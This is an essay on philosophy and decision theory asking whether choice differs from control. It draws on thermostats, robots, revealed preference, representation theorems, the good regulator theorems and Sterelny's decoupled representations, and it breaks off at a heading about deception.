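# Choice and control: does choosing require decoupled representation and preference?

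## Control, selection and choice

Control and choice are two ways a system can bring about one outcome rather than another. In engineering, control means acting to keep a measured quantity near a set value. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and the human body does it for blood sugar. Choice seems to involve more. A person choosing between two jobs thinks about what each would bring, ranks one above the other, and acts on that ranking. Philosophers, biologists, economists and engineers disagree about how fundamental the difference is.

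A third term, "selection", is useful because it leaves that dispute open. Selection is any process that settles which of several possible behaviours or outcomes occurs. A coin toss selects, a thermostat selects between heating and not heating, and a person with two job offers selects between them. One possible view is that the person's selection differs in kind from the other two because she ranks outcomes that she represents, which requires demanding inner states that a thermostat lacks and some animals may lack too.

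### How a feedback controller works

A feedback controller has a sensor, which measures some quantity y, and a reference value r, which engineers also call the set point. The controller subtracts one from the other, and the difference r − y is the error. It then acts on its surroundings in the direction that shrinks the error, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. In proportional control the strength of the action depends on the size of the error:

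u = K(r − y)

Here u is the controller's output, and the gain K is a constant that sets the output per unit of error. If a thermostat has a reference value of 20 degrees, the room is at 17, and K is 1 kilowatt per degree, then u = 1 × (20 − 17) = 3, and the heater runs at 3 kilowatts. When the room reaches 18 degrees, the error is 2 and the heater drops to 2 kilowatts.

The room may never reach 20 degrees. Suppose it is 9 degrees outside and the room loses a tenth of a kilowatt for every degree it is warmer than the street. At 19 degrees it loses 1 kilowatt, which is exactly what the heater supplies for the remaining error of one degree, so the temperature stays there. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a physics teaching page, explains that a proportional heater generally needs some leftover difference to keep supplying power. Engineers remove the shortfall by adding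 a term that sums the error over time. The same page notes that almost all domestic thermostats are cruder than the formula. They switch the heater fully on below the set point and fully off above it, with a small gap between the two switching temperatures to prevent rapid switching. The difference hardly matters to the question of choice, since both designs compare a reading with a reference value and act on the result.

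More importantly, the controller responds only to its sensor's reading. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the heater will stay off while the rest of the room goes cold.

### A robot with two errors

One machine may have to regulate two quantities. A small robot, for example, has a reference value for its body temperature and another for its battery level. A heat lamp stands at one end of its arena and a charging station at the other, so it cannot correct both at once. The robot calculates an error for each quantity and acts on whichever is larger. If the temperature error is 3 and the battery error is 5, it goes to the charging station.

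The designer has to decide how to compare those two numbers, because degrees and percentages of charge have no natural exchange rate, and that decision accounts for a good part of what look like the robot's priorities. If every 2 degrees of cold counts as one point and every 10 per cent of missing charge counts as one point, a robot that is 6 degrees too cold with half its charge gone scores 3 for temperature and 5 for charge, so it goes to recharge. If each degree counted as a point, the temperature score would be 6, and the same robot in the same condition would go to the lamp.

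Researchers do build systems like this, and they call the task the two-resource problem. In *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, Khan and Cañamero (2022) gave simulated agents a need for energy and a need for social contact, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 as the ideal. At every time step, the program computes both deficits and increases each according to any cue the agent perceives for something that could relieve it. A deficit d with a relevant cue of strength S yields a motivation of d + (d × S), and the agent acts on the larger motivation. An agent with an energy deficit of 0.3 and a social deficit of 0.4 looks for company if it perceives nothing that could relieve either. If it sees food with a cue strength of 0.5, its motivation to eat rises to 0.45, and it eats. Some rules, called *winner-take-all*, give one need full control. *Analyzing the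 Performance of “Winner-Take-All” and “Voting-Based” Action Selection Policies* tests these rules in robots against voting rules, which resolve the conflict through cooperation between the rival behaviours.

*Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) describes a physical robot with simulated charge and temperature readings. Its rule for choosing between needs is less direct than "larger error wins". The readings set the strength of two attractors in a virtual space, a flock of virtual agents drifts between them, and the flock's position determines which need the robot acts on. A small memory then supplies the colour of the lamp to seek or flee, which the robot has learned from earlier exposure. In the harder of two tests, the charger was in the hot area, so charging also meant overheating. The robot with the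 flock failed in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 6 of 13 for a version that used simple fixed thresholds instead.

Stovold and colleagues describe the robot as making decisions, using the immunologist Irun Cohen's definition of a decision as a match between a situation and an internal motive. By that definition, the simpler two-error robot also decides. In the more elaborate robot, the flock first determines which need takes priority, and only then does the memory supply a colour. Whatever the memory holds about lamps and charging therefore has no influence on whether charging takes priority over cooling. The two-error robot compares two numbers about its present condition, and the larger one steers the wheels.

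The robot has selected between two behaviours, but whether it has chosen depends on what choosing requires. An economist who defines preference as a consistent pattern of selection (revealed preference) can say that the robot prefers charging in these conditions, however it is wired. Someone who thinks choosing means ranking outcomes would require separate representations of a full battery and a warm body, but the robot has two error signals instead.

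Writers on animal welfare also distinguish choice from control, but in a different way. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define choice as choosing or selecting from more than one alternative, and control as the ability to produce desired results predictably. Control in the engineering sense does not require desires. They cite an experiment in which some monkeys could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise. Those monkeys had levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, similar to those of monkeys that never heard the noise, while monkeys without the lever had higher levels. Englund and Cronin count this as evidence about control and not about choice as such, since the animals could only manage a single stimulus, although pressing and not pressing are arguably already two alternatives. Conversely, an animal with two levers that both work at random has a choice,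 in their sense, but no control. These definitions are sensible for people who design zoo enclosures. The robot meets the definition of choice, but this does not settle its case, because "selecting from more than one alternative" does not specify how the selection comes about.

### Representation, state of affairs, preference

The stricter idea of choice uses three terms that need a plain meaning first.

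A representation is a state that stands in for something else, as a mark on a map stands in for a well. It can be accurate or inaccurate, and it can still represent the well when the well is out of sight. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* sets out a fuller test, proposed by the philosopher John Haugeland. A system represents if it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, it does so using a stand-in, and the stand-in is part of a general scheme of representation. Facchin fairly objects that the last condition is circular, but the first two are still useful. A thermostat's reading fails the first condition because the sensor sits in the air whose temperature it measures.

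A state of affairs is a way things are or could be. For example, there being water in the pool is a state of affairs even when the pool is dry. Computer scientists have a similar notion. In the textbook section *Agent Design Space*, states are the different ways the world could be, and a proposition is a feature that is true or false of a state. Its example is a thermostat, with three states for the room (cold, comfortable, hot) and two "belief states" for the device (off, heating). The word "belief" is used loosely here, since the only function the example gives the heating state is to keep the heater on.

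A preference can rank actions, such as turning left over turning right, or outcomes, such as a full battery over a warm body, and the difference matters. The philosopher David Spurrett allows for both. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he says that preferences represent or otherwise register the expected values of states, of available actions, or of pairings of the two. In *Affording Affordances*, he starts from the idea that any creature with several possible actions faces a problem of selection, and that a system of preferences is a good general solution to it. Acting on the larger error also solves the problem, at least for a robot with two needs and two places to go.

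### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the case for a strict boundary between selecting and choosing goes like this.

1. To choose is to select an option because its outcome ranks above the outcome of another option.
2. At the time of the ranking those outcomes do not yet obtain, so the chooser must represent them.
3. A state that represents an outcome for ranking cannot belong to one behaviour alone.
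4. Nor can it have only one direction of fit, which is to say that it cannot work only as a report of how things are, or only as a command to bring something about.

Therefore a system without such states selects but does not choose.

Step 1 is close to how decision theorists talk, step 3 borrows from the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny, and the worry behind step 4 owes most to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Someone can accept one of these ideas without the others. The conclusion states only a necessary condition. A system might have all the right representations and still act from habit, in which case its ranking would not affect what it does.

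Free will is a separate matter. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, restates the classic worry that if determinism is true, every act follows from the laws of nature and the remote past, and neither is up to the agent. That worry, if sound, applies to both the job-seeker and the thermostat, so it cannot distinguish them. A deterministic machine could rank represented outcomes, and a robot that picked its destination by a truly random process would not be deterministic, even though it ranked nothing. Consciousness is also a separate matter, although Verschure links it closely to responsibility. The four steps concern what inner states do, and a system could meet or fail them whether or not it feels anything.

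Step 1 is partly a definition, so an opponent can reject it and say that ranking actions is enough for choice. The best reply is probably the example of the job-seeker. If she learns that the better-paid post in fact pays half as much, she may switch to the other one without having tried either. A natural explanation is that she was ranking outcomes all along, so news about an outcome changed her ranking. But a reader who is happy to call any ranking of actions a choice will still reject step 1, and the later steps won't change that reader's mind.

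Step 2 looks like the safest of the four, but it has drawn the most direct criticism. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks are "representation-hungry", including reasoning about what is absent, non-existent or counterfactual. An outcome that has not happened yet seems a clear case. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that a thing's absence does not by itself show that a task requires representing it. They imagine a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years and keeps walking the same curve after it is removed. If she needed no representation of the sideboard while it was there, its removal cannot have given her one. They make a similar argument about mental imagery. If seeing a thing requires no representation, then imagining it, understood as partly re-enacting the seeing, may not require one either.

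The sideboard example is a weaker objection to step 2 than it seems, because the woman compares nothing and step 2 concerns outcomes that somebody ranks against each other. The point about imagery is harder to dismiss, because a person might rank two outcomes by imagining each in turn. Facchin adds that Clark and Toribio claimed only a "prima facie" need for representations and left room for an unexpected explanation without them. He also disputes the assumption that the environment usually fails to supply the information such tasks require. So the "must" in step 2 is stronger than its sources support. A safer claim is that nobody has a convincing account of how a system could rank two absent outcomes with nothing inside it to stand for either.

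Step 3 excludes states like the robot's battery error, which only drives charging. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett summarises Sterelny's contrast between detection systems, which run straight from a cue to a response, and belief-like states, which can prompt a wider range of behaviours and which Sterelny calls decoupled representations. Suppose the robot had a state for "battery full" that always sent it to the charger. Once that state occurred, the robot would have nothing left to rank. For the robot to really compare outcomes, a represented outcome has to be able to lose and lead to no action. If it wins and the usual charger is blocked, it should be able to send the robot to a different one.

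Step 4 makes a similar demand about roles, since a chooser must be able to represent an option without believing that it already holds or being directed to bring it about. Suppose a swimmer believes that the pool is full, a gardener with a hose wants it to be, and a third person, with one free afternoon, is deciding whether to fill the pool or mow the lawn. If the third person's representation of a full pool could only describe how things are, it would be mistaken when the pool was dry, and if her representations of the two options could only direct action, she would be directed to do both tasks before she had compared them.

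These last two steps also rule out the thermostat, even if it satisfies step 2. On a generous view of representation it may do so, because its setting of 20 stands for the room being at 20 degrees before the room reaches that temperature. But the setting enters a single subtraction that drives a single heater, and its only role is as the value to reach. Nobody can set the dial to 22 for comparison without also making the thermostat heat the room to 22.

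## Does every controller already have preferences?

There are two strong reasons to doubt that the thermostat and the job-seeker differ in kind. First, preference may be nothing more than a pattern in what a system selects. If so, a thermostat has preferences too, because it selects in a very regular pattern. Second, controllers may already represent the things they control, in which case the inner states that the four-step argument requires would be common. Economists and decision theorists made most of the case for the pattern view. The claim about representation comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals.

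### Preference as a pattern in selection

In the 1930s many economists explained purchases by the utility people got from goods, although nobody had a good way to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed doing without utility and working only from what people buy. In his approach, now called revealed preference theory, a shopper reveals that she prefers one basket of goods to another when she buys it although she could have afforded the other. Her purchases must also be consistent, so she must not later buy the rejected basket when she could still afford the one she bought before.

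Suppose bread costs £1 and cheese costs £2, and a shopper spends £6 on four loaves and one cheese. Two loaves and two cheeses would also have cost £6, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. The next week cheese goes up to £3, and she spends £8 on two loaves and two cheeses. Her earlier basket would now cost £7, so her two purchases conflict. If cheese had instead fallen to £1 and she had only £4 to spend, buying two loaves and two cheeses would not have conflicted with her first purchase, because the earlier basket would have cost £5.

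Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version of this condition has all the same implications for demand as the older utility theory. A shopper who meets the stronger condition behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, whatever goes on in her head.

A thermostat can meet the condition too, if an observer describes its options suitably. If the options are just "heating" and "not heating", its selections reverse all day. They become stable once the observer includes the room's temperature in each option, because the thermostat consistently selects heating over not heating at 17 degrees, and not heating over heating at 22.

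### From choices to probabilities and utilities

The shopper knows what she will get for her money, but when people are uncertain, their choices depend on both what they want and what they expect. *What Are Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides on decision theory, gives the example of someone who opens one of two doors to win either bananas or chocolate. If she opens the door that an observer thinks is more likely to lead to bananas, she may like bananas more, or she may just disagree with the observer about the doors.

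In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to work out both unknowns. It starts with a condition that the person does not care about in itself, such as whether a ball drawn from a bucket is red or white. An observer offers her two gambles. One gives her chocolate if the ball is red and bananas if it is white, and the other reverses the prizes. If she prefers one prize but is indifferent between the gambles, she must be treating red and white as equally likely.

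The observer now has the equivalent of a fair coin and can use it to measure value. Let chocolate be worth 1 and bananas 0. If she is indifferent between a certain orange and an even chance of chocolate or bananas, the orange is worth 0.5. With values in hand, the observer can measure her confidence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain prize C and a gamble that pays A if some event E happens and B if it does not. Then her probability for E is

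p(E) = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

where u is the value of each prize. If she is indifferent between the orange and a gamble that pays chocolate if it rains and bananas if it stays dry, her probability of rain is 0.5.

Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of this approach in 1954. In his theory, a person ranks acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage derived a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome from a ranking that obeys certain axioms. Results like this are called representation theorems. Their axioms vary but typically include completeness (the person can compare any two options) and transitivity (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C).

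Donald Davidson, whom *What Are Preferences?* quotes, treated values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory". This appeals to anyone who wants a shared definition, because everyday ideas about minds are loose. For example, the slides cite two philosophers who disagree about whether a single-celled paramecium is an agent when it swims. But a representation theorem proves only that a ranking can be written as if it came from probabilities and utilities, not that anything inside the person corresponds to those numbers. The theorem also starts from a ranking, so somebody still has to infer from bare movements that the person ranks one option above another.

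### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to minds in general. A chess computer's next move is much harder to predict from its circuits than from the assumption that it wants to win, knows the position and will make a sensible move. Dennett called the second method the intentional stance. In his view, if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably in many situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and it needs no special inner structure to have them.

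Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats, and he thought they differed from people in degree. A thermostat's switching device could also regulate the water level in a tank, so very little ties its inner states to rooms and temperatures. If an engineer gave the thermostat several ways to detect cold and several ways to respond, such as ordering fuel or closing windows, far fewer interpretations of those states would fit.

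In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that it is very easy for a system to fit some interpretation. They describe a system by its policy, meaning how it would act after every possible history of inputs. They imagine an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system cannot detect. A policy is optimal for that environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success. The imagined environment expresses what the system "believes" about its surroundings and what it is "trying" to do.

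They show that a policy is the only optimal policy for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that randomises is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, then each policy in it is also optimal, so the mixture cannot be the only optimum. For any deterministic policy, a theorist can always imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible.

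This gives a thermostat a goal, but it also gives one to a broken thermostat that never switches on, because we can imagine an environment in which any heating would be disastrous.

The proof relies on some generous assumptions. The theorist knows the whole policy, which nobody could learn by watching a real system for a limited time. The environment does not have to resemble the system's actual environment. Time is discrete, there are finitely many possible actions and sensor readings, and memory is unlimited.

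The last assumption matters because randomising can be the best policy for a system that forgets. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look the same and he cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses his turning. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

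A policy that fits one environment perfectly may fit many others equally well. In an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues, a shipwrecked sailor fires a flare. There is a 90 per cent chance that a ship has seen it, but he cannot tell. Waving will get him noticed again if the ship saw the flare, but only a fire will get him noticed if it did not. Since he only needs to be noticed once, he should light the fire. An observer can describe him as now certain that the flare failed, or as still thinking it probably worked but seeing no value in being noticed twice, and both descriptions fit everything he does.

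McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to identify agents by the form of their behaviour. That includes realists about preference, who think preferences are real inner states, if they hoped to define those states by behaviour alone. The theorem is also awkward for deflationists, who think preference is only a pattern, because if the broken thermostat has a goal, then having a goal is trivial.

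Dennett could answer that the intentional stance is useless for the broken thermostat, since "it stays off" is a shorter and equally good prediction. That seems right, but McGregor and colleagues say their framework cannot yet measure which interpretations are more useful. They suspect an answer will involve limits on memory and other resources.

### Hausman and the wax apple

The sailor's case is related to an old objection to revealed preference theory. Daniel Hausman has long argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this in a blog post, *Objects of revealed preference*. Someone prefers apples to bananas but takes the banana because she wrongly believes the apple is made of wax. If preference were just selection, she would prefer the banana. Once she learns the apple is real, she will take it, and the natural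 explanation is that her belief changed while her preference stayed the same.

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defines preferences using the phrase in the title. They are evaluations because they rank alternatives in a way that influences choice, and comparative because they always weigh one alternative against another. They are subjective because they concern the alternatives as the person choosing understands them. They are total because they include everything that matters to her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. A total evaluation need not be careful, and part of it may rest on a whim.

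Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. A voter does not choose who wins an election, yet her preference about the winner helps to explain her vote. In a game, a player may care which of two final moves her opponent makes, and this affects her own first move. If preferences covered only the options people can choose, economists could not describe either case properly. Their explanations would also be empty, since they could only ever say that someone chose something because they preferred it.

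Johanna Thoma's reply, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), accepts that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, but argues that preference can still be choice among the options under that description. The theorist therefore still does not have to assume an inner ranking. The woman with the banana rejected something she took to be a wax apple, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference for real apples.

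Schwarz doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone knows that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which, so he picks up the petrol. Both "a cup of water" and "a cup of petrol" are consistent with his beliefs about what is on offer, but he does not prefer petrol. Someone may also only suspect that the apple is wax, and then her choice will depend on how strongly she suspects it and how much she would mind.

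Savage's theory can deal with suspicion because it treats taking the apple as an act that leads to an apple in some states of the world and a lump of wax in others. But as Schwarz explains, the theorist then needs a description of the act that fits all of those states. "Taking the apple" doesn't fit the wax state, where there is no apple. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" fits the wax state too, but fails in a state where the person's arms have suddenly become paralysed. Schwarz concludes that this is a real problem and that neither Hausman nor Thoma has solved it.

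Hausman instead objects that most of the choices that matter to a revealed preference theorist are hypothetical, such as what a person would take if she believed both fruits were real. He thinks a disposition to choose that depends on a hypothetical belief is already a mental preference. His argument is persuasive for human preferences, but he concedes the philosopher Francesco Guala's point that animals, committees and robots can also have preferences, in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs. Hausman now says that his own account covers only human preferences.

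Thoma's other main argument is about how detailed preferences have to be. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available. The everyday explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm before an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist who wants one consistent ranking has to include the meeting in the options, and probably also how much coffee is left and whether she is in a hurry. Thoma sees no good reason to think that people form attitudes to outcomes this detailed. She thinks they have simpler wants, which they sometimes weigh against each other, and that the weighing may lead directly to a choice. It is therefore simpler to treat the detailed ranking as a summary of choices. This also lets economists apply the theory to rats and pigeons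 without a theory of how each species makes decisions.

Thoma makes a good case about how to read economic models, but it does not support the claim that people and thermostats select in the same way. Her explanation of the tea relies on a real desire to stay calm. She denies only that "preference" in a decision-theoretic model must refer to a mental state like that.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, also defends the behavioural reading, arguing that a theory can explain by unifying many facts, so a preference can explain a choice without causing it. For example, a single ranking might show how a hundred separate purchases fit together. This answers the charge that such explanations are empty, but a unifying description can also fit a thermostat's behaviour, so it does not help settle whether the thermostat chooses.

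Calling preferences mental is also not enough to exclude the thermostat; a realist has to say more about the inner states themselves. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are as real as electrons and electromagnetic fields. But as Thoma explains their position, a state is a preference if it plays the right role in explaining choices, and any agent that a decision-theoretic model captures well can have one. Depending on how strictly one defines that role, quite simple machines could have preferences.

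### Is every good regulator a model?

If controllers already contain models of the world, the realist's requirement for inner states may rule out few of them. Conant and Ashby (1970) give the classic argument that controllers do contain such models in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wanted to show that an engineer who builds a successful regulator must build a model of the system, and that the brain must do the same to keep an animal alive.

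Their proof concerns a system with events S, a regulator with events R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or hot, and the regulator can heat or cool it. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it mild. If the regulator always responds correctly, every outcome is mild and the entropy of the outcomes is zero. If it mistakenly cools one cold room in ten, 95 per cent of the outcomes are mild and 5 per cent are freezing, and the entropy rises to about 0.29 bits.

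Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator never lets the outcome vary when the system's event stays the same. If it did, shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would reduce the entropy. So if the regulator sometimes responds to the same event in different ways, all those responses must lead to the same outcome, and keeping any one of them and dropping the rest doesn't make the regulator worse. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each event, which is a function h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

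This is a very weak sense of "model". In the example, it amounts to "heat if cold, cool if hot", which is just a list of responses. Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that the two have the same structure, but the function h can map many different events to the same response. The result also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that others may do equally well without being models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex. Because entropy measures only how much outcomes vary, a regulator that kept a room at a steady 50 degrees would count as perfectly successful.

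A thermostat controls by error, which Conant and Ashby regard as primitive because the controller responds only after something has gone wrong. They contrast this with a cow in icy air, whose skin detects the cold so that its body can produce heat before its blood cools. They say their theorem still covers controllers that work by error, but the "model" in such a controller may be no more than its rule for turning readings into responses.

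### Beliefs for a doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original theorem does not prove what its title claims. They also note that artificial-life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks without an obvious internal model. Their alternative theorem applies to every good regulator, but it uses a different idea of what it means to have a model.

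The definition starts with a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A joint state pairs a state of the system with a state of its environment. The system is a good regulator if some collection of joint states lies within the good set and the system and environment never leave that collection once they are in it. An observer can then use the collection to attribute beliefs to the system. When the system is in a certain inner state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with it.

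Take a thermostat that has only two inner states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 22 or more and on when it reads 20 or less. Once the room is at 20 degrees with the heater on, it goes through the following cycle:

| Heater | Temperature now | Next reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
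| On | 20 | 21 | On |
| On | 21 | 22 | Off |
| Off | 22 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | On |

So the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 or 21 degrees when it is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on and the next reading is 22, a person with the same information would conclude that the room was at 22. The thermostat switches off, which the observer interprets as "21 or 22". This belief leaves out some detail, which the theory allows, but it is consistent with the evidence.

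Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute beliefs and a goal to a good regulator. The beliefs change consistently with the regulator's inputs, and they always imply that the goal is satisfied.

They are clear that the observer contributes a great deal. The same thermostat also keeps the room within 19 to 25 degrees from many other starting points. If the observer uses the largest suitable collection instead of the four-step cycle, the thermostat has different beliefs even though it hasn't changed. Its "on" state then means that the room is somewhere from 19 to 24 degrees, and its "off" state means that the room is somewhere from 20 to 25.

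The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" that the world is in a state in which the doorstop will keep holding the door. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and say it may not be a good idea to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose inner state changes with each clue and witness. Most of the systems that interest them lie between these two, and they do not yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

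The goal that the theorem attributes to a controller is also very simple, because it only divides states into acceptable and unacceptable. It does not rank 21 degrees above 23, or a slightly cold room above a freezing one. So even if the controller really has the beliefs attributed to it, the theorem does not show that it has preferences in the comparative sense.

### Watt's governor

Philosophers have had this argument in a more concrete form, about the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that has two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine is too slow, the arms fall and the valve opens.

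In 1995 Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a system can control something skilfully without representing it. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. That device would contain symbols for the actual and desired speeds. Watt's governor has no separate part that stores the desired speed, which depends on factors including the weight of the balls and the geometry of the linkage.

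The obvious candidate for a representation is the angle of the arms, since they rise as the engine speeds up. Van Gelder replied that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. In that case, if friction and the weight of the linkage are small enough to ignore, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle. With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds them at about 38 degrees, and one turning at 6 holds them at about 57. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38 degrees for a moment. As they rise they close the valve, which changes the speed again. Van Gelder thought that equations for this continuous mutual influence explained the governor fully, and that calling the angle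 a representation added nothing.

William Bechtel disagreed in 1998, arguing that the equations describe how the governor moves but not why this arrangement controls the engine. The governor works because the angle of its arms carries information about the engine's speed and the valve linkage uses that information. The angle therefore represents the speed. On this view, the arms' delay in responding to a change in speed is not a serious problem, since a representation can be briefly inaccurate, as a slow thermometer's reading can.

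Bechtel seems right about the delay, and his account explains what the arms are for. But the sense of "representation" is again modest. The arms are always connected to the flywheel, so they never have to stand in for something absent, and they would fail the first condition of Haugeland's test. More importantly for preference, their angle only moves the valve. The governor cannot represent a faster and a slower speed at the same time and act on the better one, so it isn't ranking anything, even if Bechtel is right about representation.

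### What a realist has to add

The realist cannot distinguish controllers that choose from those that don't by requiring more complicated behaviour alone. If a machine acted by looking up what a particular person would do after every possible history of inputs, its policy would be the same as hers, so any interpretation that fit her behaviour would also fit the machine's. If the realist thinks that she chooses and the machine does not, the difference must be in how their actions are selected.

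Requiring that selection depend on belief is not enough to exclude thermostats. A candle beside a thermostat's sensor can keep it from heating a cold room until someone takes the candle away. One could describe this as a false belief that someone then corrects, much like the woman's belief about the wax apple. This is why Guala's broader definition can include robots, and why Hausman's concession to him matters.

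The realist needs a comparison between outcomes. The system must have separate inner states for at least two outcomes, and the result of comparing those states must help cause its behavior. Its information about which action leads to which outcome must also be separate from the comparison, so that new information can change the action without changing the ranking. The woman with the fruit plausibly meets these conditions. She can rank apples above bananas while believing there are no real apples on the table. Her ranking can also affect what she puts on a shopping list or asks a friend to bring, whereas the thermostat's reading only switches the heater.

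These conditions concern inner causes, but behaviour can still be evidence for them. The gigantic table is possible only in theory, because the number of histories grows so quickly that no real system could store a response to each one. If a real system with limited memory responds sensibly to many new combinations of facts and options, that makes it much more likely that the system is comparing outcomes. This would also lend some support to McGregor and colleagues' suspicion that some interpretations are better than others because resources are limited.

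A deflationist can refuse to add any of this, and the resulting theory applies to shoppers, pigeons and thermostats alike. That may be enough for an economist who only wants to predict demand. But the theory makes it much harder to say that a system has selected something it does not prefer. If an electrician crosses a thermostat's wires so that it heats only when the room is already hot, its selections are as consistent as before, and the deflationist has to say that it now prefers hot rooms. The deflationist can call this a malfunction only by appealing to what the designer or owner wanted.

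The same difficulty arises with the man who picks up the petrol. Most people would say he wanted water and made a mistake, and would expect him to put the cup down as soon as he smelled it. A deflationist can record that he picks up one cup and then the other, and can redescribe his options each time to keep the pattern consistent. But the deflationist can't know in advance which redescription to use without knowing what the man wanted and what he believed was in the cup.

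## Representations not tied to one behaviour

According to step 3 of the argument for a strict boundary, a state that represents an outcome for ranking cannot be tied to only one behaviour. The best-known account of how animals could have acquired such flexible states is Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). But Sterelny wanted to explain the origin of beliefs, and believing that there are apples on the table is different from having the goal of getting one. His account supports step 3 only if something similar is true of goals.

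### From one cue to many uses

Sterelny starts with detection systems, in which one signal from the environment triggers one response. His example is a cockroach that runs when its hair cells register a puff of air. Spurrett explains that the air may come from a striking toad or a person swinging a magazine, and running is a good response to either. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, describes ants that carry corpses out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. The ant's inner state both represents a corpse and directs the ant to remove it. Millikan calls this a pushmi-pullyu representation.

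Detection systems are simple, so they take few resources to build and run. But anything that produces the signal also triggers the response. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and predators lure them by producing the same sequence. Spurrett notes that pure detection systems may not exist in nature, but he thinks the idea is still useful as a simplified starting point.

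An animal can improve on a detection system by combining several cues, a strategy Sterelny calls robust tracking. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which must then tell the cuckoo's egg from their own. A warbler considers the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. If one cue is misleading, the others may still be accurate.

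Even several cues may leave the bird uncertain. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, treat egg rejection as a problem of picking out a signal from noise, with a threshold for acceptance that can change. Suppose that a cuckoo would cost a warbler four chicks, and that throwing out one of her own eggs by mistake would cost her one. If p is the probability that an odd-looking egg is a cuckoo's, keeping it has an expected cost of 4p and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. She does better to reject it when

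4p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 0.2. If p is 0.1, she should keep the egg. Now suppose she sees a cuckoo near the nest, and such a sighting is three times as likely if the egg is a cuckoo's as it is if the egg is hers. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so p becomes 0.25 and she should reject the same egg. The warbler does not have to do this calculation to behave as if she had. But however many cues she combines, they all affect a single decision about whether to throw out an egg.

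Sterelny's other improvement is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in more than one way. An animal that has noticed a predator might run, approach it, or keep feeding but watch more closely, perhaps depending on its own condition.

An animal with both improvements has what Sterelny calls decoupled representations. These are inner states that track some part of the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Sterelny regards them as belief-like, at least in humans, and calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because they help with many actions.

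### Why deception might favour decoupling

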